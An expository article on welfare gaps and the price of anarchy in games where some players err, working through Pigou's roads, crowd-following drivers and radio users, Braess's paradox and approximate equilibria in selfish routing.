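# Welfare gaps between equilibrium and the social optimum when some players err, and how to bound them

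## Equilibrium, the best possible welfare and the gap between them

The welfare gap of a game is the difference between the largest total payoff the players could reach together and the total they reach when each pursues only their own payoff. In the standard example, described by the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou in 1920, drivers choose sensibly between two roads but together waste a quarter of their travel time. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have proved limits on how large the gap can be in whole families of games, such as road traffic, auctions and shared networks. Most of these proofs assume that every player chooses well. Real populations also include people who follow habit, copy others, misjudge their payoffs or intend harm, and fewer papers study how the gap changes when some players behave in these ways.

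In a game, each player chooses from a set of actions and receives a payoff, a number that depends on everyone's actions. An outcome s lists the action each player takes. The social welfare W(s) is the sum of the players' payoffs. If players bear costs instead, the sum is the social cost C(s), and smaller is better. An outcome is an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) if no player could gain by changing only their own action. These definitions follow Apt and Schäfer (2011), *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in which players choose their actions without randomising. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, as Roughgarden (2015) points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*.

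On Pigou's roads, one unit of traffic made up of very many drivers travels between two points. The constant road takes time 1 however many drivers use it. The variable road takes time x, where x is the fraction of the traffic on it. (The time a road takes at a given load is its latency.) The average travel time is therefore

C(x) = (1 − x) + x².

As long as anyone is on the constant road, the variable road is quicker, so drivers keep switching until all are on it. At that equilibrium, x = 1 and everyone takes time 1. If half the drivers used each road, those on the constant road would still take time 1, those on the variable road would take 1/2, and the average would be 3/4, the lowest possible. Nobody would be worse off than at the equilibrium. But the split is unstable, because each driver on the constant road could halve their own time by switching.

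### The benchmark

The welfare benchmark is

W* = sup W(s), with s ranging over all outcomes.

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no outcome's welfare exceeds. It replaces the maximum in games that have none. Suppose two players each name a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and each receives the number the other named. Total payoff can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it, so W* = 2. Every outcome of this game is an equilibrium, because neither player's number affects their own payoff.

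With finitely many players and actions, a best outcome always exists. Randomising cannot improve on it, because expected welfare is then an average of W(s) over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and an average never exceeds its largest term. In a two-car version of Pigou's roads, for example, the variable road takes half a unit of time per car on it. The cars' total time is 1.5 if they use different roads and 2 if they use the same road, whichever it is. If each driver tosses a coin, they end up on different roads half the time, so the expected total is 1.75, which is worse than the best total of 1.5.

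In a very large population, an outcome is a distribution μ, which gives the fraction μᵢ of the population choosing each action i, and the payoff u(i, μ) from an action depends on that distribution. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the benchmark as the supremum of Σ μᵢ u(i, μ) over all distributions. The argument about averages no longer applies, because the payoffs change with the weights μᵢ. Putting all the traffic on either of Pigou's roads gives an average travel time of 1, so an analyst who compared only those two outcomes would find no gap. Splitting the traffic evenly is a third outcome, not a coin toss between those two, and its average travel time is 3/4.

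### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the least possible cost. They called the result the coordination ratio. By the time of the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (2009), it had the name that stuck, the price of anarchy. Earlier work, they observed, had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which amounts to assuming some implicit coordination, whereas they wanted to know the cost of having none. The ratio at the best equilibrium is now the price of stability. For payoffs one divides the benchmark by equilibrium welfare, so that both prices are at least 1. (Some authors, Vyas and colleagues among them, turn the payoff ratio upside down and get numbers of at most 1.)

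The price of anarchy and the price of stability differ in the two-car game. Both cars taking the variable road is an equilibrium, since each trip takes time 1 and would also take 1 on the other road. One car on each road is also an equilibrium, because the driver on the constant road would gain nothing by switching. The price of anarchy is therefore 2/1.5 = 4/3 and the price of stability is 1. With a large population, the bad equilibrium is the only one, so both prices are 4/3.

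Randomising cannot raise the best possible welfare, but it can produce bad equilibria. In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's first example, two agents each send one unit of traffic over either of two identical links. If each tosses a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy, and the expected load on the busier link is 3/2. With one agent on each link, it would be 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured social cost by the load on the busiest link, but summing the agents' costs gives the same ratio in this case (3 to 2).

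If the latency of each road e is aₑx + bₑ when it carries traffic x, with neither coefficient negative, no road network has a larger relative gap between equilibrium and optimum than Pigou's. *Game Theoretical Analysis for Selfish Routing with Oblivious Users* (Kim, 2008) reproduces a short proof by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses. Let xₑ be the traffic on road e at equilibrium and yₑ the traffic under any other routing of the same drivers.

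1. At the equilibrium latencies every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving drivers around while holding those latencies still cannot lower the total. Hence C(x) ≤ Σ (aₑxₑ + bₑ)yₑ.
2. Because (yₑ − xₑ/2)² is never negative, xₑyₑ ≤ yₑ² + xₑ²/4. Substituting this gives C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4.
3. Rearranging gives C(x) ≤ (4/3) C(y), and y may be the optimum.

The first step can fail when some drivers err. If a driver is on a needlessly slow route, switching them to a faster one while holding latencies fixed would lower the total latency, so the inequality need not hold. A bound that allows for error has to replace that step or add a term for how much the inequality is violated.

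### Ratio or difference

The price of anarchy is a ratio and the welfare gap is a difference, so a change to the costs can alter one and not the other. Suppose that every driver must first cross a bridge that takes time 1. This changes nobody's incentives, but it raises the equilibrium cost from 1 to 2 and the optimal cost from 3/4 to 7/4, so the gap stays at 1/4 while the ratio falls from 4/3 to 8/7. Measuring time in minutes instead of hours multiplies the gap by 60 and leaves the ratio unchanged. Apt and Schäfer state the general rule that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number does not change the price of anarchy or the price of stability, but adding a constant can.

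The constant used to turn costs into payoffs can greatly change the price of anarchy. If each trip is worth 2 to the driver, the benchmark on Pigou's roads is 1.25, equilibrium welfare is 1, and the price of anarchy is 1.25. If each trip is worth 1, the benchmark is 0.25, equilibrium welfare is 0, and the price of anarchy is infinite. Drivers behave identically in both cases, and the welfare gap is 1/4 in both. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the standard bounds. Those bounds require straight-line costs with a non-negative intercept, which excludes a cost such as 2x − 1, where a machine needs one second for a single job and two more seconds for each additional job. The paper proves that once such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even in games with two players and two strategies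 each, and even though the costs stay positive and increasing at every possible load.

The difference has its own weakness, which is that an observer cannot determine it from the players' choices alone. For example, Pigou's game can be changed so that noise from the constant road adds 1 − x, the share of drivers on that road, to every driver's cost. A single driver cannot affect the noise, so all of them still take the variable road. But the average cost is now 2(1 − x) + x², which is smallest at the equilibrium, x = 1, so the gap is zero.

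Most theorems give ratios, because ratios have no units and can be compared across games. A ratio bound can be converted to a bound on the gap. If the price of anarchy is at most ρ, a cost gap is at most (ρ − 1) times the least possible cost, and a payoff gap is at most (1 − 1/ρ)W*. But the conversion doesn't make a ratio bound informative in a game where a large constant far exceeds the part of the total that players can influence.

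### Splitting the gap when some players err

Suppose a share β of the players err, meaning that for whatever reason they do not choose a best response, while the others optimise. An equilibrium is now an outcome in which no optimising player could gain by changing only their own action. Bounding the gap first requires a few choices of definition, which differ between papers.

One choice is whose welfare to count. Kim adds up the travel time of all drivers, including those who err. Vyas and colleagues study erring players who follow the majority, and also compare each group separately with the joint optimum. The choice is harder to avoid when players are malicious, because the analyst must decide whether their satisfaction at other people's losses counts as welfare.

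The gap can be measured at the worst equilibrium or the best. Roughgarden defends using the worst because a bound on it covers every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one will occur. However, Piliouras and colleagues show that in the textbook congestion games that prove the bounds tight, a broad class of learning processes would reach the worst equilibrium only from a negligible set of starting points. The bounds still hold, but this result is a reason to expect better welfare in practice. The price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, is more useful to a planner who can suggest an outcome to the players.

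The last matter is whether the comparison may change what the erring players do. The benchmark W* allows it, since the supremum covers everybody's actions. The conditional benchmark does not. Write e for the erring players' actions and o for the optimising players' actions, so that an outcome is a pair (o, e). The conditional benchmark is

W*(e) = sup W(o, e), with o ranging over the optimising players' choices and e held fixed.

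The gap then splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

W* − W(o, e) = [W* − W*(e)] + [W*(e) − W(o, e)].

The first bracket is the loss from errors. It is the welfare that the erring players put out of reach even if everyone else were to cooperate perfectly. The second is the strategic loss, which arises because the optimising players pursue their own payoffs. For a given e the loss from errors is the same at every equilibrium, so the choice between worst and best bears only on the strategic loss. (If the erring players react to the others, as followers of a majority do, one must also say whether it is their actions or their rule of behaviour that stays fixed.)

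On Pigou's roads, let a share β of the drivers take the constant road out of habit. The others all choose the variable road, which takes them 1 − β. The average cost is

β + (1 − β)²,

and subtracting 3/4 leaves a gap of (β − 1/2)². With nobody erring the gap is 1/4. It shrinks as the habit spreads, reaches zero when exactly half the drivers have it, and then grows back to 1/4.

| Share β on the constant road | Average cost | Gap | Loss from errors | Strategic loss | Time of each optimising driver |
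|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | none left |

The rows for 0.2 and 0.8 have the same cost for different reasons. With a fifth of the drivers on the constant road, some of the others could join them to reach the ideal split, but none will, so the whole gap is strategic loss. With four fifths there, the variable road is underused and the remaining drivers already do what is best for everyone by taking it, so the whole gap comes from errors. Advice or tolls aimed at the optimising drivers could close the gap in the first case but would not reduce it in the second.

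Only the optimising drivers benefit. Drivers with the habit take time 1 whatever the value of β, as they would if nobody erred. Once β passes 1/4, the optimising drivers are faster than the average driver at the social optimum. A measure that counted only them would keep improving long after the total had begun to worsen.

The calculation is the same whether drivers take the constant road by mistake or because an authority sends them that way. Apt and Schäfer mention a related quantity, the Stackelberg threshold, which is the smallest share of traffic that must be routed centrally for the total to improve on equilibrium. On Pigou's roads, any positive share is enough.

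The direction of the error matters as much as its frequency. If the habit is to take the variable road instead, the optimising drivers join it as before, and the cost stays at 1 for every β. Kim studies such drivers, called oblivious, who pick whichever route would be shortest if the roads were empty, as someone might from a map. They choose the variable road because it takes no time when empty. The other drivers then reach an equilibrium among themselves, with latencies shifted to count the oblivious traffic as already on the road. *On the degradation of performance for traffic networks with oblivious users* (Karakostas, Kim and colleagues, 2011) covers the same kind of driver.

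The gap stays at 1/4 as β increases, but its composition changes. Up to β = 1/2, it is all strategic loss. Beyond that, it splits into a loss from errors of (β − 1/2)² and a strategic loss of β(1 − β).

Oblivious drivers are harmless here only because the optimising drivers wanted the same road. Suppose the variable road were far more prone to congestion, with latency 100x. Without errors, one driver in a hundred would use it, and the cost would be 1, barely above the optimum of 0.9975. If a fifth of the drivers took it because it looks quick on the map, they would need time 20 each, the rest would need 1, and the average would be 4.8. Since the optimising drivers already keep off that road, the whole gap is loss from errors. A steeper latency can make this gap arbitrarily large, so Kim concludes that a bound covering oblivious drivers has to depend on the particular network as well as β.

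Different errors can also produce identical traffic. Saray, Pozderac and colleagues (2025), in *The benefit of ignorance for traffic through a random congestible network*, suppose that every driver is unsure which road is which. Drivers judge each road by a weighted average of its true latency and the latency it would have if it were the other type, with weight w of at most 1/2 on the second. On Pigou's roads a fraction w of the traffic then takes the constant road, and the cost is 1 − w(1 − w), which is the habit formula with w in place of β. But the gap splits differently, because all the drivers err. Holding the erring players' behaviour fixed leaves nothing to optimise, so the whole gap counts as loss from errors even when w is close to zero. The split is therefore much less informative when everyone errs a little than when some players err and others optimise.

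The rebound past β = 1/2 occurs because too many drivers on the quiet road also cause wasteful congestion, and other games need not show it. In the public goods game that Apt and Schäfer analyse, each of n players has a budget b and chooses how much to pay into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor c > 1 and shared equally. When c is below n, an optimising player pays nothing, although welfare is highest when everyone pays in full. The price of anarchy is c. If a share β of players always pays in full, the gap is (1 − β)(c − 1)nb, which falls linearly to zero as β rises to 1 and consists entirely of strategic loss.

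### The kinds of error

What the erring players do varies a good deal from one model to the next. The main kinds are these:

- Fixed habit. Some drivers always take the same route, some firms leave their prices alone while rivals adjust, and some people never cooperate whatever the others do.
- Imitation, where road users or radio users choose whatever most of the others have chosen.
- Tolerance of small losses, as when a driver accepts a route slightly slower than the quickest. Outcomes of this sort are approximate equilibria, the subject of *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (2026).
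- Misjudgement, where players do optimise, but against the wrong costs.
- Malice, which includes traffic sent to cause delay and computer owners who falsely claim to be protected against a virus.
- Altruism. A driver who gives weight to the delay they cause others is not choosing a best response for themselves, and so counts as erring even when the total improves.
- Erratic or unknown behaviour. In the extreme case the analyst assumes nothing at all about what these players do, and computer scientists call them Byzantine.

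## Road users and radio users who follow the crowd

Unlike drivers with a fixed habit, people who follow the majority switch when the majority switches, so an analyst has to work out their choices along with everyone else's. Vyas and colleagues study a very large population in which a share β of the players take the most popular action and the rest optimise. They apply the model to drivers choosing routes and to radio users choosing how strongly to transmit.

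Followers and drivers with a habit have different effects even on Pigou's two roads. A few drivers who always take the constant road reduce the gap a little. A few followers leave it unchanged, because they join the majority on the variable road. But once followers make up half of the traffic, they can all take the constant road and count as the majority there. This gives the optimal even split, so the gap at the best equilibrium drops abruptly from 1/4 to zero.

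### Which equilibria survive and which appear

Let there be n actions. As before, μᵢ is the share of the population choosing action i. Write rᵢ for the share among the optimising players alone. Then

μᵢ = (1 − β)rᵢ + β if i is the most popular action, and μᵢ = (1 − β)rᵢ otherwise.

An outcome is an equilibrium if every action that optimising players use is a best response to μ, and the followers all take the action with the largest μᵢ. If actions tie, the followers all take the one that comes first in a fixed list. The optimising players respond to the whole population because followers cause congestion too. The followers also look at the whole population, themselves included, because in practice nobody can tell who in a crowd is optimising.

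Call the equilibria of the same game without followers classical. The main theorem of Vyas and colleagues is that the equilibria with followers are exactly these:

- every classical equilibrium in which some action has a share of at least β;
- every outcome in which the most popular action has a share of exactly β, all of it followers, and every other action in use is a best response.

To prove this, note that all the followers choose the most popular action, so its share is at least β. If that action is a best response, then everyone is playing a best response and the equilibrium is classical. If it isn't, no optimising player chooses it, so its share is exactly β. Conversely, take a classical equilibrium in which the most popular action has a share of at least β. It remains an equilibrium when all the followers are assigned to that action and the optimising players make up the rest of the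 distribution, because no optimising player gains by switching. A classical equilibrium therefore disappears only when every action has a share below β.

The theorem implies that followers change nothing while their share β is below 1/n. The shares of players on the n actions add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/n and therefore exceeds β. Some optimising players must then choose the most popular action alongside the followers, so it is a best response.

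With n identical roads, each taking a time equal to its share of the traffic, 1/n is the exact threshold. Without followers the traffic spreads evenly, which is also the optimum. Once β exceeds 1/n, no road in the even split can hold all the followers. They crowd onto one road, the others spread over the rest, and the gap is

(n/(n − 1)) (β − 1/n)².

If a fifth of the drivers on ten such roads are followers, the average travel time is 11% above the optimum. As the number of options grows, fewer followers are needed to disrupt the classical outcome.

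The threshold is higher when all the optimising players prefer the same action. Vyas and colleagues give an example with three products, the first of which is always the best buy, and state that followers can settle on another product once β reaches 1/3. That conflicts with their own rule for followers, because at β = 0.4 the best product still has 60% of the buyers, so the followers would switch to it. Followers can keep choosing a different action only if they outnumber the optimising players, or if the numbers are equal and the tie is broken in their favour. The same correction applies to both of the paper's main applications, where the threshold is 1/2 whatever the number of actions.

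### How the two groups fare

A second theorem shows that a follower's payoff never exceeds an optimising player's payoff or the benchmark W*, taken here per player. The first bound holds because optimising players play best responses. The second holds because the population's average payoff is at most W* and lies between the payoffs of the two groups, so followers get at most the average. Optimising players can do better than W*. At an equilibrium that is also classical, both groups receive the same payoff, which is no higher than W*.

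Followers can make optimising players worse off, although Vyas and colleagues also write that optimising players always benefit from followers. That claim holds in the paper's examples, but the theorem doesn't imply it. Suppose a messaging app gives each user a payoff of 1 plus the share of the population using it, while a rival app gives 1/2. Without followers, everyone chooses the first app and receives 2. If 60% of people are followers who use the rival, the optimising players still choose the first app but receive only 1.4. Followers who stay off the better action help optimising players when crowding lowers its payoff, but hurt them when its payoff rises with use.

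### A new road that makes journeys worse

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can lengthen journeys when drivers choose their own routes, a result now known as Braess's paradox. According to *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (2026), Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is likely in a natural model of random networks, so it does not depend on one contrived map. *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) describes it as frequently observed in people.

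The network of Vyas and colleagues begins with two routes between the same endpoints, one through town A and one through town B. Each route has a narrow stretch and a wide stretch. A narrow stretch costs each driver ρ times the share of the traffic on it, where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily it clogs. A wide stretch never clogs but has a toll of 1. The narrow stretch comes first on the way through A and last on the way through B. With shares μ_A and μ_B on the two routes, the average cost is

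1 + ρ(μ_A² + μ_B²).

This is lowest when the traffic splits evenly, at 1 + ρ/2. The even split is also the only classical equilibrium, so optimising drivers produce no gap at all. It disappears when β exceeds 1/2, because neither route then carries enough traffic to hold all the followers. In the new equilibria the followers fill one route and the optimising drivers take the other, at an average cost of

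1 + ρ(β² + (1 − β)²).

The gap is 2ρ(β − 1/2)². All of it comes from errors, since the optimising drivers already choose the roads that keep the total cost lowest. The gap is zero at β = 1/2, because the new equilibrium there is the even split, and it grows smoothly as β rises. With ρ = 0.8, the cost rises from 1.4 at β = 1/2 to 1.656 at β = 0.9.

A free link from A to B now gives drivers a new route, the shortcut, which uses both narrow stretches and avoids both tolls. It replaces the toll of 1 on either old route with a narrow stretch that costs at most ρ. Since ρ is below 1, every optimising driver takes the shortcut whatever the others do. Without followers, everyone takes it at a cost of 2ρ, which exceeds the old cost of 1 + ρ/2 whenever ρ is above 2/3. With ρ = 0.8, the new link raises everyone's cost from 1.4 to 1.6.

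A planner could have made the link useful by sending a quarter of the drivers over it and dividing the rest equally between the old routes. The average cost would then be 1.375, the lowest possible with ρ = 0.8. For any ρ of at least 1/2, the lowest average cost is (4ρ − 1)/(2ρ). The ratio of equilibrium cost to least cost is therefore 1.6/1.375, or about 1.16, when ρ = 0.8. As ρ approaches 1, the ratio approaches 4/3, the limit for networks with straight-line latencies.

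Once β reaches 1/2, the followers can instead stay on one of the old routes while the optimising drivers take the shortcut. Say the followers go through A. Everyone then uses the first narrow stretch, only the optimising drivers use the second, and only the followers pay a toll, so the average cost is

β + ρ + ρ(1 − β)².

The table gives the average cost with ρ = 0.8.

| Share β of followers | Without the new link | With it, followers on an old route | With it, everyone on the shortcut |
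|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.400 | not an equilibrium | 1.600 |
| 0.5 | 1.400 | 1.500 | 1.600 |
| 0.75 | 1.500 | 1.600 | 1.600 |
| 0.9 | 1.656 | 1.708 | 1.600 |

At β = 1/2 the best available cost jumps down from 1.6 to 1.5, and the ratio to the benchmark falls from 1.16 to 1.09. This improvement leaves the followers worse off. Each has a cost of 1.8 and each optimising driver 1.2, whereas everybody would have a cost of 1.6 if all took the shortcut. As β rises further, more drivers pay the toll and fewer use the second narrow stretch, which is by then nearly empty. Beyond β = 3/4 the followers' equilibrium is the worse of the two, and at β = 0.9 its ratio is 1.24.

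The make-up of the gap, measured with the followers held on the route through A, also changes. At β = 1/2, the optimising drivers could lower the average cost to 1.3875 if most of them went through B, so nearly all of the gap of 0.125 is strategic loss. At β = 0.9, the lowest average cost they could achieve is 1.656, by leaving the shortcut empty. Of the gap of 0.333, 0.281 is loss from errors, and the remaining 0.052 is the extra cost that the new link causes in that equilibrium.

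Whether the link harms traffic depends on a comparison with the two-route network at the same β. With ρ = 0.8, the link raises the average cost in every equilibrium as long as β is below 0.854. Above that share, it lowers the cost if the followers take the shortcut and raises it if they stay on an old route. The cutoff for any ρ above 2/3 is

(1 + √(3 − 2/ρ))/2.

It rises with congestion, and at ρ = 0.9 more than 94% of the drivers would have to be followers before the link could help at all. Even then it helps only because the followers have made the old network so lopsided that putting everybody on the shortcut is an improvement. (Vyas and colleagues also report a small region, with ρ just above 2/3 and β between 1/3 and 1/2, where the link helps. It relies on equilibria that their rule for followers excludes.)

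Followers can also make a link harmful when it would help under classical theory. With ρ = 0.6, the link lowers the cost from 1.3 to 1.2 if everyone optimises, but raises it from 1.408 to 1.424 if 80% of drivers are followers and stay on an old route.

Light congestion allows much larger ratios. With ρ = 0.1, the optimum is for everybody to take the shortcut, at a cost of 0.2. If 90% of the drivers follow each other along an old route and pay its toll, the average cost is 1.001, about five times the optimum. The ratio grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, so the 4/3 bound for optimising drivers can fail when some drivers follow others.

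All these figures count the toll as a cost, which is right if it stands for a fixed travel time. If the toll is money that goes to public funds, and the planner counts it as a transfer, the link looks far worse. With ρ = 0.8 and no followers, the cost of congestion alone rises from 0.4 to 1.6.

### Radio users who transmit too strongly

In the second application, radio users share a band of frequencies, and each chooses a power level from 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/n. A stronger signal carries more data but interferes with everybody. If the average power is c, a user transmitting at level p gets a payoff of p(1 − c), so the average payoff is c(1 − c). The benchmark is the maximum average payoff, 1/4, which occurs at c = 1/2, for example when everyone transmits at half power.

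Full power gives a user the highest payoff whenever c is below 1, because one user has no effect on the average. Optimising users therefore all transmit at full power, c rises to 1, and everybody receives nothing. The welfare gap equals the whole benchmark, and the price of anarchy is infinite.

Once followers outnumber the optimising users, they can hold a lower level, 1/j, by themselves. (At exactly β = 1/2 the two levels tie, and the list that settles ties begins with full power.) The average power is then

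c = 1 − β(1 − 1/j).

With only two power levels, full and half, equilibrium welfare is zero for every β up to 1/2. Above that, it is 1 − (1 − β)² of the benchmark, so it jumps to three quarters of the benchmark and then climbs towards all of it. A third level makes the jump larger, because followers at one-third power offset more of the others' interference. The best equilibrium then reaches 8/9 of the benchmark just above β = 1/2, and all of it at β = 3/4. In general, with n levels, welfare jumps to 1 − 1/n² of the benchmark.

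When β exceeds 3/4, followers at one-third power are quieter than ideal. The average power falls below 1/2 even though all the optimising users are at full power, so a small gap reopens, and it is loss from errors. Once β exceeds 6/7, half power is better for the followers than one-third power.

In the new equilibria, both optimising users and followers gain, unlike on the roads. At β = 3/4, with the followers at one-third power, an optimising user receives 1/2, twice the benchmark, and a follower receives 1/6. Without followers, every user would receive nothing. Following helps radio users because it can keep them on an action that harms others less than the one they would otherwise choose. In the two-route network, optimising drivers already reach the optimum, so following can only lower welfare.

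The old equilibrium, with everyone at full power and zero welfare, also survives for every β, because the followers are matching the majority and the optimising users are playing a best response. So a guarantee that covers the worst equilibrium does not improve with more followers. With two power levels and the followers at full power, the optimising users could still raise welfare to (1 − β²)/4 by turning down to half power. Errors therefore account for β²/4 of the welfare loss, and the rest is strategic.

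### How a crowd comes to follow itself

In every new equilibrium, the followers choose an action that no optimising player takes, so they are following only each other. Vyas and colleagues suggest this could happen if a small loyal group or an advertising campaign gave the action an early lead, or if optimising players favoured it at first and then left. These explanations are plausible, but they make the result depend on what the followers can see.

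If the followers could identify the optimising players and copied the majority of them, they would always play a best response, and every new equilibrium would disappear. In the two-route network with β above 1/2, no equilibrium at all would remain, because the followers would overcrowd whichever route most of the optimising drivers had chosen, and those drivers would leave it.

Imitating the most successful people also differs from following the majority. In the three-route network, drivers on the shortcut have faster journeys than the followers on an old route, so anyone who copied the drivers with the fastest journeys would take the shortcut. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, study people who copy the highest earners, mixed with others who prefer either common or rare actions. With two actions,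 the share of a finite population choosing each one can fluctuate forever. They prove that these fluctuations shrink to zero as the population grows.

An equilibrium is also a poor forecast if play never reaches it. *Two Choice Behavioral Game Dynamics with Myopic-Rational and Herding Players* (Agarwal, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2025) models players who arrive one after another and choose once. Optimising players take the best action given the choices so far, and followers take the most popular one. With two actions, the share of players choosing each action converges with probability one.

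*Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for two actions to any number of types of player, and proves that play can cycle for ever when there are three or more actions. Its worked example is a concert queue with three classes of service. Some customers avoid crowds and some compare themselves with the other queues, but none follow the crowd.

Followers can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Take a population playing rock-paper-scissors, where rock earns the share playing scissors minus the share playing paper, and likewise for the others. The only classical equilibrium has a third of the population on each action. If the followers' share β is between 1/3 and 1/2, that equilibrium is impossible, because the followers all choose the same action and make up more than a third of the population. No other equilibrium replaces it. When the followers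 play rock, all the optimising players prefer paper. They outnumber the followers, so paper becomes the most popular action and the followers switch to it, which makes scissors the best response. This game is a counterexample to the claim by Vyas and colleagues that for every β of at least 1/n, each action is the followers' choice at some equilibrium.

The road and radio games cannot cycle, because the optimising players never change their action. While half power is ahead of full power, a share β of new arrivals choose half power and the rest choose full power, so the lead as a share of the population tends towards 2β − 1. Half power usually stays ahead if β is above 1/2, but if β is below 1/2, full power eventually overtakes it and the followers switch. The early arrivals determine which equilibrium results.

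In the radio game, the first optimising user has no earlier choices to observe and picks full power, and so does the first follower, because of how ties are settled. Everyone after them does the same. The good equilibrium does not arise unless someone intervenes, however many followers there are.

### Steering the followers

A small intervention can be enough. Suppose a planner first places L users at half power, and then users arrive at random, a share β of them followers. While half power is ahead, each arrival extends its lead by one with probability β and cuts it by one otherwise. If the lead ever reaches zero, the followers switch to full power for good. The standard formula for such a random walk gives the probability that this never happens as

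1 − ((1 − β)/β)^L.

With β = 0.6, ten users at the start succeed 98% of the time, even if millions arrive later. With β = 0.51, it takes about a hundred. With β of 1/2 or less, no fixed number is enough in the long run.

Vyas and colleagues treat steering as a game with three stages. A controller promotes an action, the followers adopt the most promoted action, and the optimising players then reach an equilibrium among themselves. The controller works backwards, comparing the outcomes of promoting each action. In their product example, a manufacturer that earns more from the second-best product advertises it heavily, and a share β of customers buy it. They assume that the controller can create any influence it wants, and they leave out the cost of promotion.

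A planner has less freedom to steer optimising players than followers, because optimising players can refuse. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) considers recommended routes that drivers accept only if the expected cost is within some tolerance of the lowest available. Followers don't need that assurance about cost. Agarwal and colleagues find that an organiser can get more participation in an activity for a smaller reward when some invitees are followers.

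But followers give a planner only coarse control, because they all move together. With ρ = 0.8, the average cost in the three-route network is lowest when traffic is divided among all three routes. A planner who can only choose where the whole crowd goes cannot get the average cost below 1.5, compared with the benchmark of 1.375.

The controller may also have aims other than total welfare. Vyas and colleagues note that the optimising players could lead the followers, or mislead them. In the radio game with three power levels and β = 0.9, welfare reaches 99% of the benchmark if the followers use half power and 96% if they use one-third power. The optimising users would still promote one-third power, because it raises their own payoff from 0.45 to 0.6. On the roads, with ρ = 0.8 and the same share of followers, a planner would bring everybody onto the shortcut, at a cost of 1.6 each. The optimising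 drivers would rather keep the followers on an old route, because their own cost is then 0.88, although each follower's is 1.8.

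## Drivers who accept a slightly slower route or misjudge costs

Following the majority can take a driver far longer than the best route would, but many errors are smaller. People keep to a familiar road that takes a minute longer, or accept a navigation app's suggestion if it looks about as fast as the alternatives. An ε-approximate equilibrium is an outcome in which every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the quickest route available in the same traffic. With ε = 0.01, nobody could save more than about 1% of their time by switching.

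Every exact equilibrium satisfies this condition, but so do many other outcomes, some with a lower total cost and some with a higher one. Since all the drivers may err, comparing an outcome's total cost with that of the exact equilibrium is more useful here than splitting the gap. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, by Yu Cheng and Tianle Jiang, works out how much the two costs can differ.

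### How a 1% tolerance can save 9%

On Pigou's two roads, a small tolerance has a small effect. Drivers who accept a route up to 1% slower than the fastest will take the constant road only while the variable road takes at least 1/1.01 times as long. About 1% of the traffic can therefore move to the constant road, and if it does, the average time falls by about 1%.

Cheng and Jiang then join ten copies of Pigou's network end to end, so that every driver chooses between a constant and a variable road ten times. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road at every stage, and the journey takes 10. If each driver instead takes the constant road at exactly one stage, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, every variable road carries 0.9 of the traffic and takes 0.9. Each driver's journey then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1, while the quickest route, which uses only variable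 roads, takes 9. Every driver's journey therefore takes about 1.1% longer than the quickest route but 9% less time than at the exact equilibrium.

Each driver takes the constant road at one stage, where it is 11% slower than the variable road. Drivers accept this because it adds only 0.1 to a journey of 9. At the other nine stages, each driver benefits because other drivers take the constant road.

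More tolerance allows each driver to take the constant road more often, but the first percent is worth the most:

| Stages on the constant road, out of 10 | Journey time | Quickest route | Tolerance needed | Saving against equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 9 | 1.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 8 | 5% | 16% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 7 | 12.9% | 21% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 50% | 25% |

The last row is the optimum. In this network, a tolerance of 1.1% is enough to close 36% of the welfare gap, and closing all of it requires a tolerance of 50%. Tolerance makes these outcomes acceptable to drivers but doesn't guarantee them, because everyone taking the variable roads is still an equilibrium. Something has to coordinate the drivers, such as an app that spreads the detours evenly.

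### The largest possible changes

For latencies that are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients, Cheng and Jiang prove that the total cost of an ε-approximate equilibrium is above or below the equilibrium cost by a fraction of at most about √(dε) when ε is small. This bound does not depend on the number of roads or the number of different journeys people make. They also give exact limits for every ε, and networks that reach them. With straight-line latencies and a tolerance of 1%, the total can fall by up to 8.6% or rise by up to 11%. With latencies of degree 4, which climb much more steeply as a road fills, these limits grow to 17% and 24%.

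The limits are much tighter on series-parallel networks. A single road is series-parallel, and so is any network made by joining two series-parallel networks end to end, or side by side between the same start and finish. Pigou's roads and the ten-stage chain are series-parallel, but the Braess network is not, because its link between the two towns crosses from one route to the other. The depth h of a series-parallel network is the largest number of roads on any route through it.

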